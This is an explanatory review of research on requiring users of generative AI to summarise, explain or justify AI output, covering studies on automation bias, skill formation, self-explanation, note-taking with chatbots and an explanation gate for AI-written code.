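# Requiring users to summarise, explain or justify when they use generative AI

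## What forced explanation is and how its effects are measured

Forced explanation is any tool feature or course rule that makes users of generative AI summarise, explain or justify something in words before they can continue working. Generative AI here means software such as ChatGPT that produces text or code on request. In a writing exercise at a US university, for example, students drafted a short research proposal and a language model suggested eight revisions. The students had to accept or reject each revision and write a brief reason before the model rewrote the draft with the accepted changes.

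Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) built the exercise in *Think Before You Accept* because commercial writing assistants make it easy to accept edits without thinking about them. These assistants usually show a long list of edits, followed by a single prompt to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while judging each edit takes real work. Some teachers already require students to justify their decisions, without waiting for evidence that this helps. *Think Before You Accept* cites press reports of instructors in Australia who have students keep a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words justifying each decision about an AI output.

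People who favour such rules hope that users will catch more of the AI's errors and continue to understand their own work. Researchers need different tests to measure these two outcomes.

### The parts of a forced explanation

Features that look similar on screen can differ in ways that plausibly matter, so it helps to compare them part by part. Each has a trigger (the event that brings up the demand), a question, the user's answer, a check on that answer, and a consequence. In the writing exercise, each of the eight suggestions triggered a question about why the student accepted or rejected the edit. The student answered by typing a reason, sometimes as short as "worth adding". There was effectively no check, since nobody judged the reasons before the model went ahead, and the only consequence of writing one was that the student could move on.

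Students keeping the Australian logs answer nearly the same question, but the log is a main piece of assessed work, so their reasons can affect their grade. This adds accountability, the expectation of having to answer to someone for a decision. An explanation gate is stricter still, because it blocks the use of AI output until a person or a program has judged the user's explanation of it good enough. A student in the writing exercise could write something like "looks fine" and still use the AI's output, but a programmer at a gate could not.

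The question also determines whether the user has to summarise, explain or justify, which people often confuse. Suppose an assistant advises a student to report a town's median household income instead of the mean, because a few very rich households pull the mean upward. To summarise the advice is to restate it more briefly, as in "use the median". To explain it is to say how or why it works. For example, if ten millionaires move in, the mean rises a good deal but the median hardly changes. To justify is to give a reason for a decision about the advice, which usually requires something from outside it. A student who wants to estimate the revenue from a flat income tax could explain the advice perfectly and still be right to reject it, since total income is the mean multiplied by the number of households.

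Summarising, explaining and justifying give users different chances to notice a mistake. A user can accurately summarise a wrong answer without noticing that it is wrong. Explaining an answer should expose faulty reasoning behind it, but only if the user tries to follow that reasoning. A written justification, meaning a stated reason for accepting or rejecting a particular AI output, directs the user's attention to that decision, but users can complete most forms with a vague reason.

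Self-explanation, a related term from psychology, means explaining material to oneself while learning it. Learners can do this silently and without being prompted. It becomes forced explanation when a tool or teacher requires them to say or write the explanation.

### The problem it is meant to solve

The case for forced explanation rests partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. Recent evidence comes from five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Everyone faced the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5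 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong. Much of this research is hard to interpret because following good advice is sensible, so heavy use of a reliable assistant reveals little about anyone's judgment. Using a model that was almost always wrong avoids that problem.

In one experiment, participants who asked for help saw one of three pre-recorded wrong answers. People without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with it. When the advice appeared on the screen unrequested, the figures were 35% and 1%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rating on a scale of 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Since the AI groups gave more answers but fewer correct ones, the advice must have led some participants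 to drop a correct answer that they knew or could have reached.

Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying participants for accuracy. Participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When a reminder of the payment appeared beside every question, they asked the AI for help less often (on 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27) and got more questions right (16%, up from 11%). They still declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who had the same incentive and no AI. So people can use their own judgment more when they have a reason to, but small payments restore only a little of it. Other prompts, including forced explanation, might do more, though none of the five experiments tested forced explanation. The design also doesn't show how people behave with an assistant that is usually right, which is the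 ordinary situation and arguably the harder one, because errors are rare and checking seldom finds one.

Surveys of ordinary work support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people in knowledge-based jobs about 936 tasks they had done with AI. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. These findings rely on self-reports, and the direction of cause is unclear.

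The other worry is that people who rely on AI learn less from the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package for running several jobs at once in the programming language Python. Each had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio, and a random half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just met. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary from Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest a plausible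 reason, which is that the median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the median programmer with AI ran into one.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
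| Began with questions, ended by handing over all the code writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The comparison in the table is observational, so it doesn't show that using the assistant in a particular way preserves skills. Participants were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, but those who had it chose how to use it. Those who asked conceptual questions may already have known more about this kind of programming, or cared more about learning it, and might have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and Anthropic cautions in its summary that the analysis doesn't draw a causal link between usage patterns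 and learning.

The experiment also did not test forced explanation, in which users do the explaining. The high scorers mostly asked the AI to explain things to them. Their habits did not clearly beat working without AI, since the largest high-scoring group averaged 65%, about the same as the programmers who had no AI. Participants who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted it, which suggests that friction may not help by itself.

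### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right. The two terms don't cover every kind of careless use. Lee and colleagues point out that a person may accept a correct but mediocre answer without thinking, which is not strictly overreliance.

Discrimination is how well a person's decisions to accept or reject AI output match whether the output is sound or flawed. A simple measure is the acceptance rate for sound output minus the acceptance rate for flawed output. Someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin scores zero.

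This is why a fall in acceptance alone proves nothing. An invented user sees twenty edits, ten sound and ten flawed, and accepts eight of each. The user makes ten right decisions by accepting eight sound edits and refusing two flawed ones. The user then has to give a reason on a form each time, finds this tedious, and accepts only five of each. Overreliance falls from 80% to 50%, but underreliance rises from 20% to 50%. The user still makes ten right decisions, and the index is zero before and after. If eighteen of the twenty edits had been sound, which might be more realistic for a good assistant, the same drop in acceptance would have reduced the right decisions from about fifteen to ten.

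*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises this distinction by comparing the real person with two ideal decision-makers who make the best possible use of the information on the screen. One accepts whatever share of the AI's recommendations is best. The other must accept the same share as the real person but chooses the best ones to accept. The difference in score between the two ideals is the reliance loss, which comes from relying on the AI too much or too little. The difference between the constrained ideal and the real person is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting recommendations in the wrong cases.

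If a careful reader could spot every flaw in the invented example, the free ideal gets all twenty decisions right. At sixteen acceptances, the constrained ideal accepts the ten sound edits and six flawed ones, and rejects the other four flawed ones, so it gets fourteen decisions right. The user's shortfall of ten decisions is then six from reliance and four from discrimination. With the form, acceptances fall to ten and the constrained ideal could get all twenty right, so the user's shortfall, still ten, is all from discrimination. The form has corrected how many edits the user accepts but has not improved the user's ability to tell sound edits from flawed ones.

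Some experiments still do not measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 that did, but excluded several others that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched to its answer. Agreement and switching rates do not distinguish following good advice from following bad advice. Trust ratings do not measure appropriate reliance either, because a person can trust a system that merely agrees with them.

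Most of the experiments in the review had people answer first, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. The first answer lets researchers count how often people who started out wrong switched to the right answer when the AI was right, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether someone who gave the same wrong answer as the AI was misled by it or had already made that mistake.

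Researchers can rarely make this comparison with writing and coding tools, because the user often has no first answer. The practical alternative is to plant flaws in some of the AI's output, then measure how often users accept the sound items and how often they accept the flawed ones. Tao and colleagues did this, and found that requiring users to give reasons widened the gap between the two acceptance rates from 16 to 45 percentage points.

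### Measuring learning

None of these measures shows what a person has learned, because the AI is still available while the person decides. Measuring learning requires an unaided test of what the person can do without the AI, such as the quiz on Trio. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, explains why using competitive programming. One programmer may use AI in place of practice and another alongside it, and the two can produce the same AI-assisted work while differing in skill. Yao followed 10,419 users of an open practice site with no enforced limit on AI and linked them to the entry lists of supervised in-person contests that ban it.

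Supervision matters because some participants use AI when they aren't supposed to. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the no-AI group did so, and in the next, after explicit warnings, 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without such safeguards, an online quiz may measure how well people use AI rather than what they know. Timing matters too, since a quiz given minutes after the task cannot measure what people remember a month later.

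A feature could help users catch AI errors without helping them learn to do the task themselves. For example, a trainee bookkeeper's software might require a reason for every AI suggestion. The trainee finds that a quick comparison with the original invoice exposes most bad suggestions, writes "matches invoice" or "doesn't match", and catches nearly all the errors. Given a blank ledger a month later, the trainee is no better at deciding which account a payment belongs in.

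A second trainee has to explain each AI-made entry in full sentences, and learns from this how the accounts fit together. That trainee would do well at the blank ledger. But one of the AI's entries uses last year's tax rate, and the trainee correctly explains how the tax follows from that rate without catching the error. An experiment that measured only caught errors would favour the first program, and one that measured only unaided skill would favour the second.

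### From diagnosis to AI interfaces

The idea of designing tasks to make people stop and think predates chatbots, and much of it comes from medicine. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could learn to interrupt them by monitoring their own reasoning. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, placed this approach within a wider range of forcing functions. The strongest are physical constraints, such as removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards, which makes one fatal mistake impossible there. Fixed if-then rules are weaker, and gentle nudges are the weakest. They describe a cognitive forcing function as a rule that makes the clinician consider alternatives, and that works only if the clinician consciously applies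 it.

Interface designers adopted the term but built the rule into the software instead of relying on users to apply it themselves. In research on AI, a cognitive forcing function is a step built into a task that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think. Forced explanation and making the user wait for the AI's answer are both examples. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such steps reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation of the AI's advice.

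Attempts to reduce diagnostic errors through training or structured reflection have had mixed results, which gives some reason for caution. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained to counter their biases made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases, and another study in which training in cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases. A structured form of reflection also did not improve students' diagnoses in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*.

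Part of the trouble may be that people have to remember to use a rule they were trained in. Software can fix that more easily than it can fix a lack of knowledge. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do. If the same holds for users of AI, a compulsory pause will mostly help those who know enough to use it. A student who has never studied a field cannot tell, just by thinking longer, that a model has made up a theory in that field.

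## Summarising and explaining AI output to understand and remember it

The benefit of a forced pause depends partly on what people have to write during it, because summarising and explaining involve different mental work. Most of the evidence on both comes from studies of people learning from textbooks and worked problems, which tend to be accurate. AI answers are less reliable, so the findings may not fully apply to them.

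### What each act demands

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) had eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) study a textbook passage on blood circulation. They read that a wall called the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs while the left side pumps it to the rest of the body.

A decent summary would be "the heart is two pumps, one for the lungs and one for the body". To write it, a pupil has to pick out the main point (the two sides send blood to different places), leave out minor details (the split runs lengthwise), and rephrase what remains, which is hard without knowing what the words mean. But the summary contains only information that was already in the text.

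One pupil in the study explained the same lines by calling the septum "a divider so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". The text hadn't mentioned mixing; she inferred it, probably from what she knew about walls. That inference helps answer a question like why a hole in the septum would make oxygen delivery less efficient, whereas a pupil who had only the summary would have to work out the septum's purpose during the test. Chi and colleagues made the same distinction, counting a remark as a self-explanation only if it went beyond the text and classing restatements as paraphrases.

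Explaining can also show people what they don't understand. A pupil who tries to say why the heart needs a wall down the middle, and can't, has found a gap that they might never have noticed by writing "the septum divides the heart". Studies of students learning skills such as physics problem solving and programming from examples fit with this. Those who explained the examples to themselves learned more and also judged their own understanding more accurately, a pattern that *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect* (VanLehn, Jones and Chi, 1991) sets out to account for. But this correlation could arise simply because stronger students explain more.

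It also matters whether the text is still on the screen, especially for summaries. With the text in view, people can produce a passable summary by deleting sentences and swapping a few words, and they can easily mistake the clarity of the text for their own understanding. If they write the summary the next day without the text, they have to recall the content, which is practice for recalling it again later, and they find out what they have forgotten. They might remember that the heart has two sides but be unable to say which one supplies the lungs. This should give them a more realistic idea of what they could do without the text. However, people misremember things, so they need to check the summary against the original afterwards.

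### The self-explanation effect

Research on self-explanation began with observation. In 1989, Chi and a different group of colleagues asked eight college students to say whatever they understood as they read worked examples in a physics textbook. The four who later did best on the problems averaged 82% and had given an average of 15.3 explanations per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had given 2.8. As with the students VanLehn and colleagues discuss, this difference doesn't show that explaining caused the learning.

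The 1994 experiment tested whether pupils would learn more if someone asked them to explain what they read. Fourteen pupils had to explain what each of the text's 101 sentences meant, while ten others read the text twice. Between the first test and the last, the explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the rereaders' by 22. On the hardest questions, which required pupils to infer things the text didn't state, the explainers gained 22.6 points and the rereaders 12.5. Pupils could look back at the text during the test, so it measured understanding more than memory.

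The comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of explaining. At 22 points in the text, the experimenter also asked the explainers what a particular part of the system was for, and many of the hard questions depended on knowing this. So the explainers had some guidance about what to think about, as well as being asked to explain. They also spent far longer on the text, averaging 2 hours 5 minutes compared with 1 hour 6 minutes for the other pupils, even though Chi and colleagues had those pupils read it twice to roughly equalise the time.

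The explanations were often wrong. Chi and colleagues compared four pupils who explained a lot with four who explained little. The high explainers produced 87 explanations each on average, of which 61 were correct, and the low explainers produced 29, of which 14 were correct. So about 30% of the high explainers' explanations and about half of the low explainers' contained a mistake, even though the pupils were working from a good textbook. All four high explainers still ended up with a correct picture of how the circulatory system works, plausibly because a pupil who guesses wrongly about one sentence often finds that a later sentence doesn't fit the guess. Someone who explains a single mistaken AI answer doesn't get that correction.

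Later studies are more convincing in aggregate. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, reports a meta-analysis of 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants, first published with four colleagues in 2018. Learners who were prompted or told to explain scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who were not, which puts the average explainer ahead of about 71% of the other group. The benefit was 0.50 on tests of remembered knowledge and 0.53 on tests of transfer, meaning the use of what one has learned on a new kind of problem. It was 0.79 for studying a text, which is probably the closest match to reading an AI's answer, and 0.36 for studying worked examples, though differences between types of task could be due to chance.

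The most relevant result for AI users may be that people who produced their own explanations did better than people who were given a prepared one, by 0.35 standard deviations across six studies. A chat assistant can supply a prepared explanation on request. According to what Bisra calls the coverage hypothesis, self-explanation works only by adding information that the text left out. If that were true, the assistant's explanation should work just as well, and often better, since it is more likely to be complete. The advantage over people who got no additional explanation was larger, at 0.67 standard deviations, so the added information probably accounts for part of the benefit, and the work of producing the explanation for another part.

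Individual studies have had different results, however. In one that Bisra describes, learners who received explanations did better on questions that required inference. In another, supplied explanations worked as well as the learners' own, and learners did better still when they had to compare the two. An AI tool could easily set up this comparison by asking for the user's explanation before showing its own. This would also fit with Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where the programmers who scored well had mostly asked the assistant for explanations.

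The meta-analysis doesn't establish whether summarising helps, because Bisra and colleagues left out studies that combined it with self-explanation. They did this to isolate the effect of explaining.

### Comparing people who spend the same time

People who explain usually study for longer, which could improve their scores by itself. Among the comparisons that Bisra pooled, the benefit averaged 0.72 standard deviations in the 16 where the explainers took longer, and 0.41 in the five where both groups took about the same time. This difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with extra study accounting for some of the effect. Another 47 of the 69 comparisons came from studies that didn't report whether the times differed. Bisra also describes an experiment by McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson in which some primary school children explained maths solutions while others used the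 same time to solve extra problems. The two groups did about equally well.

In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a language model checking the written explanations. Their 92 participants, recruited online in the United States, practised introductory calculus for 60 minutes. Everyone had to keep trying each problem until they got it right. One group then moved straight to the next problem. Another first had to pick the correct explanation of the answer from three options. The third group had to write an explanation, which the model marked red, yellow or green. After two inadequate attempts, the model showed them a good one.

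That makes it a rather lenient form of forced explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the task is to explain why a curve can be unbroken at a point and still have no definite slope there. The first attempt is "Because it is what it is". The next mentions a sharp corner, which is nearly enough. The last almost copies the explanation the model has just given.

| What participants did after each correct answer | People | Problems completed | Score before | Score after |
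|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved on | 29 | 58.9 | 75.2% | 84.6% |
| Chose an explanation from a list | 35 | 43.8 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Wrote an explanation and got AI feedback | 28 | 16.9 | 76.0% | 85.2% |

The differences between the final scores could easily be due to chance. An hour spent explaining 17 problems seems to have been about as useful as an hour spent solving 59, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

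Chen and colleagues did find one advantage for people who wrote explanations. The final test included questions that no one could answer from the information given, so the correct answer was "not enough information". Participants had to choose an answer and explain it. The writing group's explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher than those from the group that had just moved on (p = 0.030). The writing group also chose the right answer more often, by 9.3 points, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.183).

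This result is interesting because recognising that one lacks the information to answer is a valuable skill for anyone who works with AI, but the evidence is thin. Each participant answered only two of these questions on the final test, and the result was the only clearly significant one among several measures of transfer. A language model scored the explanations on the same four-level scale it had used during practice, so the writing group had just spent an hour learning what sort of explanation gets a good mark. They had also received feedback and seen model explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the writing itself caused the result. More than half of the people who passed the initial screening dropped out, although at similar rates in each group.

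Whether equal time is the right comparison depends on what people would otherwise do with the time. A student with a free hour before an exam can spend it explaining a few problems or solving many, and on this evidence either is fine. An office worker who has to explain an AI's answer before continuing would otherwise have spent those three minutes on the next task, not on practice problems. For that worker, the larger, unadjusted benefit is closer to the truth, because the extra study time is part of what the requirement to explain provides. That extra time is also taken from paid work.

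### Taking notes alongside a chatbot

None of the experiments so far had people summarise anything that an AI wrote. The closest large trial concerns note-taking, which usually involves a lot of summarising. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) had 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 in seven English schools study two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. They analysed the results of 344 pupils. For one passage, every pupil could question a chatbot about the text (it ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model). For the other, a randomly chosen group took notes without the chatbot, and the rest took notes with it. Three days later, they all took an unannounced test with no chatbot and no notes.

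| Average score three days later | Chatbot only | Notes only | Chatbot only | Chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *First group* | *First group* | *Second group* | *Second group* |
| Facts stated in the passage (out of 20) | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Questions requiring inference (out of 12) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Ideas recalled without any cue (out of 50) | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

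Pupils scored higher with notes alone than with the chatbot alone on all three measures, by 0.44 standard deviations for facts, 0.38 for inference and 0.21 for free recall. They spent only about a minute longer when they took notes, and adjusting for that made no difference to the results.

Taking notes as well as using the chatbot helped much less. The benefit was 0.13 standard deviations for facts and 0.14 for inference, both only just significant, and there was none for free recall. Kreijkes and colleagues found a likely reason in the notes. For about a quarter of the pupils who did both, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's replies. For 16% of them, more than 90% did. These pupils had done little of the selecting and rephrasing that makes notes useful.

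This did not show in the length of the notes. Pupils wrote about 100 words on average with or without the chatbot, so a tool that required a minimum number of words would have accepted their notes either way. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest blocking pasting, or having pupils finish with the chatbot before they start their notes. Both suggestions are sensible, but the experiment tested neither. Finishing with the chatbot first would make the task more like summarising from memory, particularly if the chatbot's replies disappeared from the screen.

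The trial had no group that only read the passage, so it's unclear whether note-taking helped pupils, the chatbot hindered them, or both. The test covered only the two passages, but many pupils had asked the chatbot about related matters, such as Nelson Mandela's life or why Americans feared communism, and may have learned things the test didn't measure. The pupils in the notes-only condition took notes on a textbook passage, so the trial's strongest result isn't about AI output.

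The pupils were poor judges of what worked. Those who tried the chatbot and note-taking separately rated the chatbot as more helpful for understanding and learning, and 42% preferred it, while 27% preferred taking notes. If a tool lets people choose how to study, many may therefore choose the less effective method.

### Asking for a summary during an AI search

In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) asked people to summarise what they had learned from an AI. Forty university students had up to 25 minutes to research how AI affects education using Perplexity, an AI search tool that cites its sources. All of them took notes, and half also received metacognitive prompts, which are questions that direct people's attention to their own thinking. The prompts appeared to come from the software, but a researcher watching the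 session sent them by hand. Some asked whether an answer matched what the student had expected, or which perspectives might be missing. The last one asked for a summary of the main points learned.

Students who received the prompts explored more topics than those who did not (4.9 on average, compared with 2.6), and more of them pursued an idea through follow-up questions (16 of 20, compared with 10 of 20). The result for topics is fairly strong (p = 0.006), but the result for follow-up questions is borderline (p = 0.047). It is also weaker than it looks, because Singh and colleagues compared the groups on nine measures of behaviour, and one of these could well fall below 0.05 by chance. Students with prompts also opened more of the cited sources (3.75, compared with 2.75), but the difference was not significant.

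The summary can't explain much of this, because it came when students said they had finished or had four minutes left, and most of the searching was over by then. Several students said it helped them pick out the key points or check that they had understood. One avoided most of the work by asking Perplexity for a summary of the topic and then summarising that. The design allowed this, and students could also ignore the prompts altogether, so strictly speaking this wasn't forced explanation.

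More importantly, Singh and colleagues didn't test what the students knew afterwards, so we can't tell whether exploring more topics led them to learn more. They also didn't plant any errors for the students to find.

There is very little direct evidence on whether summarising an AI's answer helps people understand or remember it. Research on related questions is also sparse. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) reports that few studies have examined how AI tools for reading and note-taking affect comprehension, and Klopukh (2026) says much the same about studying with ChatGPT. A useful experiment would be easy and inexpensive to run. Participants would read AI answers, then some would summarise them with the answer in view, some would summarise them from memory, and some would spend the same time rereading. Everyone would be tested without the AI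 some days later.

My best guess from the textbook research is too weak a basis for a rule, but the mechanism is plausible enough that the experiment seems worth running.

### An accurate summary of a false answer

Even if summaries turn out to help people remember AI answers, some of those answers will be wrong. For example, a pupil might ask an assistant how the Cuban missile crisis ended and be told that the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba after the United States publicly promised to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Most of this is right, but the promise about Turkey was secret. The United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba.

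The tool then asks for a summary, and the pupil writes: "The Soviets took their missiles out of Cuba. In return, the Americans announced that they would take theirs out of Turkey." This is a good summary, because it is brief, faithful to the answer and in the pupil's own words. The next morning the pupil writes it again from memory and recalls every point. But the exercise has made the pupil more likely to give the wrong answer in an exam.

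Checking the summary wouldn't help if a teacher or program only compared it with the assistant's answer. The pupil would get full marks. A classmate who half remembered a history lesson and correctly wrote that the Americans "secretly agreed" to remove the missiles would lose a mark for differing from that answer.

Asking for an explanation instead may not work any better. The pupil might write that both sides gave something up in public, so neither looked weak. This is an intelligent inference, of the kind that helped the eighth-graders understand the heart, but it makes the false version more coherent, and explaining a mistaken belief can strengthen it. However, a pupil who already knew that many Americans at the time thought the Soviets had simply backed down might see that this doesn't fit with a public exchange.

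Pupils could also look for outside information, but they seem to rarely question an AI's answers without prompting. In the trial by Kreijkes and colleagues, pupils sent the chatbot 4,929 messages and questioned its trustworthiness in only six. A summary could make checking easier, because it reduces a long answer to a few claims that someone can look up. For example, pupils could check "The Americans announced that they would take theirs out of Turkey" in a textbook in a minute, but the tool would have to prompt them to do it.

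## Explaining AI-written code before it can be used

Some programming tools keep AI-written code out of a project until the user has explained it well enough. Code suits this requirement because AI assistants deliver it in blocks that other software can hold back. Understanding is also easier to test with code than with a pupil's summary of a history answer, because researchers can break a program, take the AI away and see who can fix it.

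In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), Sankaranarayanan used an explanation gate called VibeCheck, which required users of the code editor Cursor to explain AI-written code before they could use it. The name refers to "vibe coding", or telling an AI what a program should do and accepting the code without studying it.

### How VibeCheck works

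VibeCheck treats text as AI-written when two or more lines, or at least 50 characters, appear in the editor in a single step, since nobody types that fast. The rule depends only on size, so it also catches code that programmers paste from their own old projects, and it misses very short AI edits. Some of these short edits matter a great deal, such as changing "over 18" to "18 or over" in an age check.

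A window then blocks the code and shows the user an instruction to "explain its causal logic. How does it handle state updates?" State is the information a program holds at a given moment, such as the list of courses a student has signed up for. The question is the same for all code, even code that mostly changes the colour of a button.

A second AI model scores the answer from 1 to 5. Sankaranarayanan used OpenAI's GPT-4o for this and told it to act as a teaching assistant for a course in React, a toolkit for building web pages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code. Sankaranarayanan used a different model for scoring because models tend to give higher scores to text in their own style. This precaution would matter mainly if users submitted explanations written by the coding assistant.

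The scale adapts SOLO, a scheme from education research that grades answers by how well they connect ideas.

| Score | What the explanation does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the code, goes in a circle or misses the point | Blocked |
| 2 | Names one relevant feature without connecting it to anything | Blocked |
| 3 | Explains how the parts interact and why the code works | Passes |
| 4 | Also begins to consider unusual cases, possible bugs or limitations | Passes |
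| 5 | Covers these fully and applies the idea to other situations | Passes |

Participants in the experiment built a page where students enrol in courses. When a student clicks on a course, the page sends a request to a server, which may refuse it, for example because the course is full. One of Sankaranarayanan's sample answers, "when you click it the course is added to the list", scores 1, since anyone could see that without reading the code. Another, which names the function that sends the request and adds that the page then changes, scores 2. It is more specific, but it would be equally true of a faulty page that added the course even when the server refused.

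A passing answer has to connect the request to the change on the page. For example, a user might write this description, which fits the working page but not the faulty one: "It waits for the server's reply and only adds the course if the server accepts the request. Otherwise it puts the list back, so students never see a course they aren't enrolled in."

Any score below 3 leaves the window locked. The judging model then replies with two or three guiding questions, and is instructed not to give the answer away. For the user who scored 2, a good question would be "What does the student see when the course is full?" The user can then try again as many times as needed.

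A user can reach the pass mark without noticing a bug. Bugs and limitations come up only at a score of 4, while a 3 requires explaining why the code works, which assumes that it does. Suppose an assistant writes code that charges a customer's card again whenever the bank doesn't reply. A user could explain that connections sometimes fail, so the program retries to save the customer's order. This explanation deserves a 3 because it links cause and effect. But the bank may have taken the first payment before the connection failed, so some customers will pay twice.

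### The experiment

Sankaranarayanan recruited 78 people in the United States, of whom 53 were undergraduates in computer science or related subjects and 25 had recently finished coding bootcamps. They all knew some JavaScript, the language React is written in, but had never used React professionally. Each had up to 90 minutes to build the enrolment page. One group worked without AI, another used the AI assistant freely, and the third used the same assistant with the gate.

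Sankaranarayanan then removed the AI, planted a bug and gave everyone 30 minutes to fix it. The working page waited for the server's reply before showing a course, and undid the change if the server rejected it. The page with the bug did neither, but it looked fine as long as the server accepted every request.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26 | 26 | 26 |
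| Average score for working features | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Requirements completed | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Fixed the bug without AI | 18 (69%) | 6 (23%) | 16 (62%) |

The two AI groups built pages of about the same quality (p = 0.64), but 77% of the unrestricted group then failed to fix the bug, compared with 39% of the gated group and 31% of those who had worked without AI.

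With 26 people per group, the size of the benefit is quite uncertain. The gap between the two AI groups is 38.5 percentage points. Its variance is 0.615 × 0.385 / 26 plus 0.231 × 0.769 / 26, or 0.0159, and the square root of that gives a standard error of 12.6 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way produces a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 63 points. Newcombe's method, which suits small groups better, gives 12 to 59. So the gated group's advantage is unlikely to be chance, but it could be modest or enormous. (The counts give a chi-square of 12.7 for the three groups, slightly below the 13.8 that Sankaranarayanan reports, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

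By Newcombe's method, the gated group could also have been from 31 points worse to 17 points better than the group without AI, so the experiment can't establish that the gate fully makes up for having an AI write the code. The group without AI is also harder to interpret. Sankaranarayanan argues that the repair required no new knowledge because participants had already built a working version of the enrolment code, but only the two AI groups had done so. The group without AI ran out of time with less than half of the requirements met.

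Sankaranarayanan also reports a single figure for "epistemic debt", the gap between what people have built and what they understand. It is a group's average score for working features minus the percentage of the group that fixed the bug. The debt was 69.3 points with unrestricted AI and 27.6 with the gate. The figure is hard to interpret because it subtracts a share of people from a share of features. A group can also reduce its debt by building a worse page, and about 3 of the 42 points of improvement come from the gated group's lower feature score.

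People did the repair task without help, so it gives evidence of what they understood. It came straight after the building phase, so it can't show whether that understanding lasted. The experiment also didn't measure whether the gate helped people catch errors in the AI's code before accepting it, because nobody planted any. The gated group's pages worked no better than the unrestricted group's, but scores were around 90%, which left little room for improvement.

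Other research suggests that AI doesn't usually harm understanding this much. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Oertel, Klünder and Hebig had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of code themselves and another with an AI chat assistant. The participants then searched both for errors the researchers had added. They found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves, and were 20% faster. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, by contrast, people who had worked without AI were three times as likely to fix the bug as the unrestricted group.

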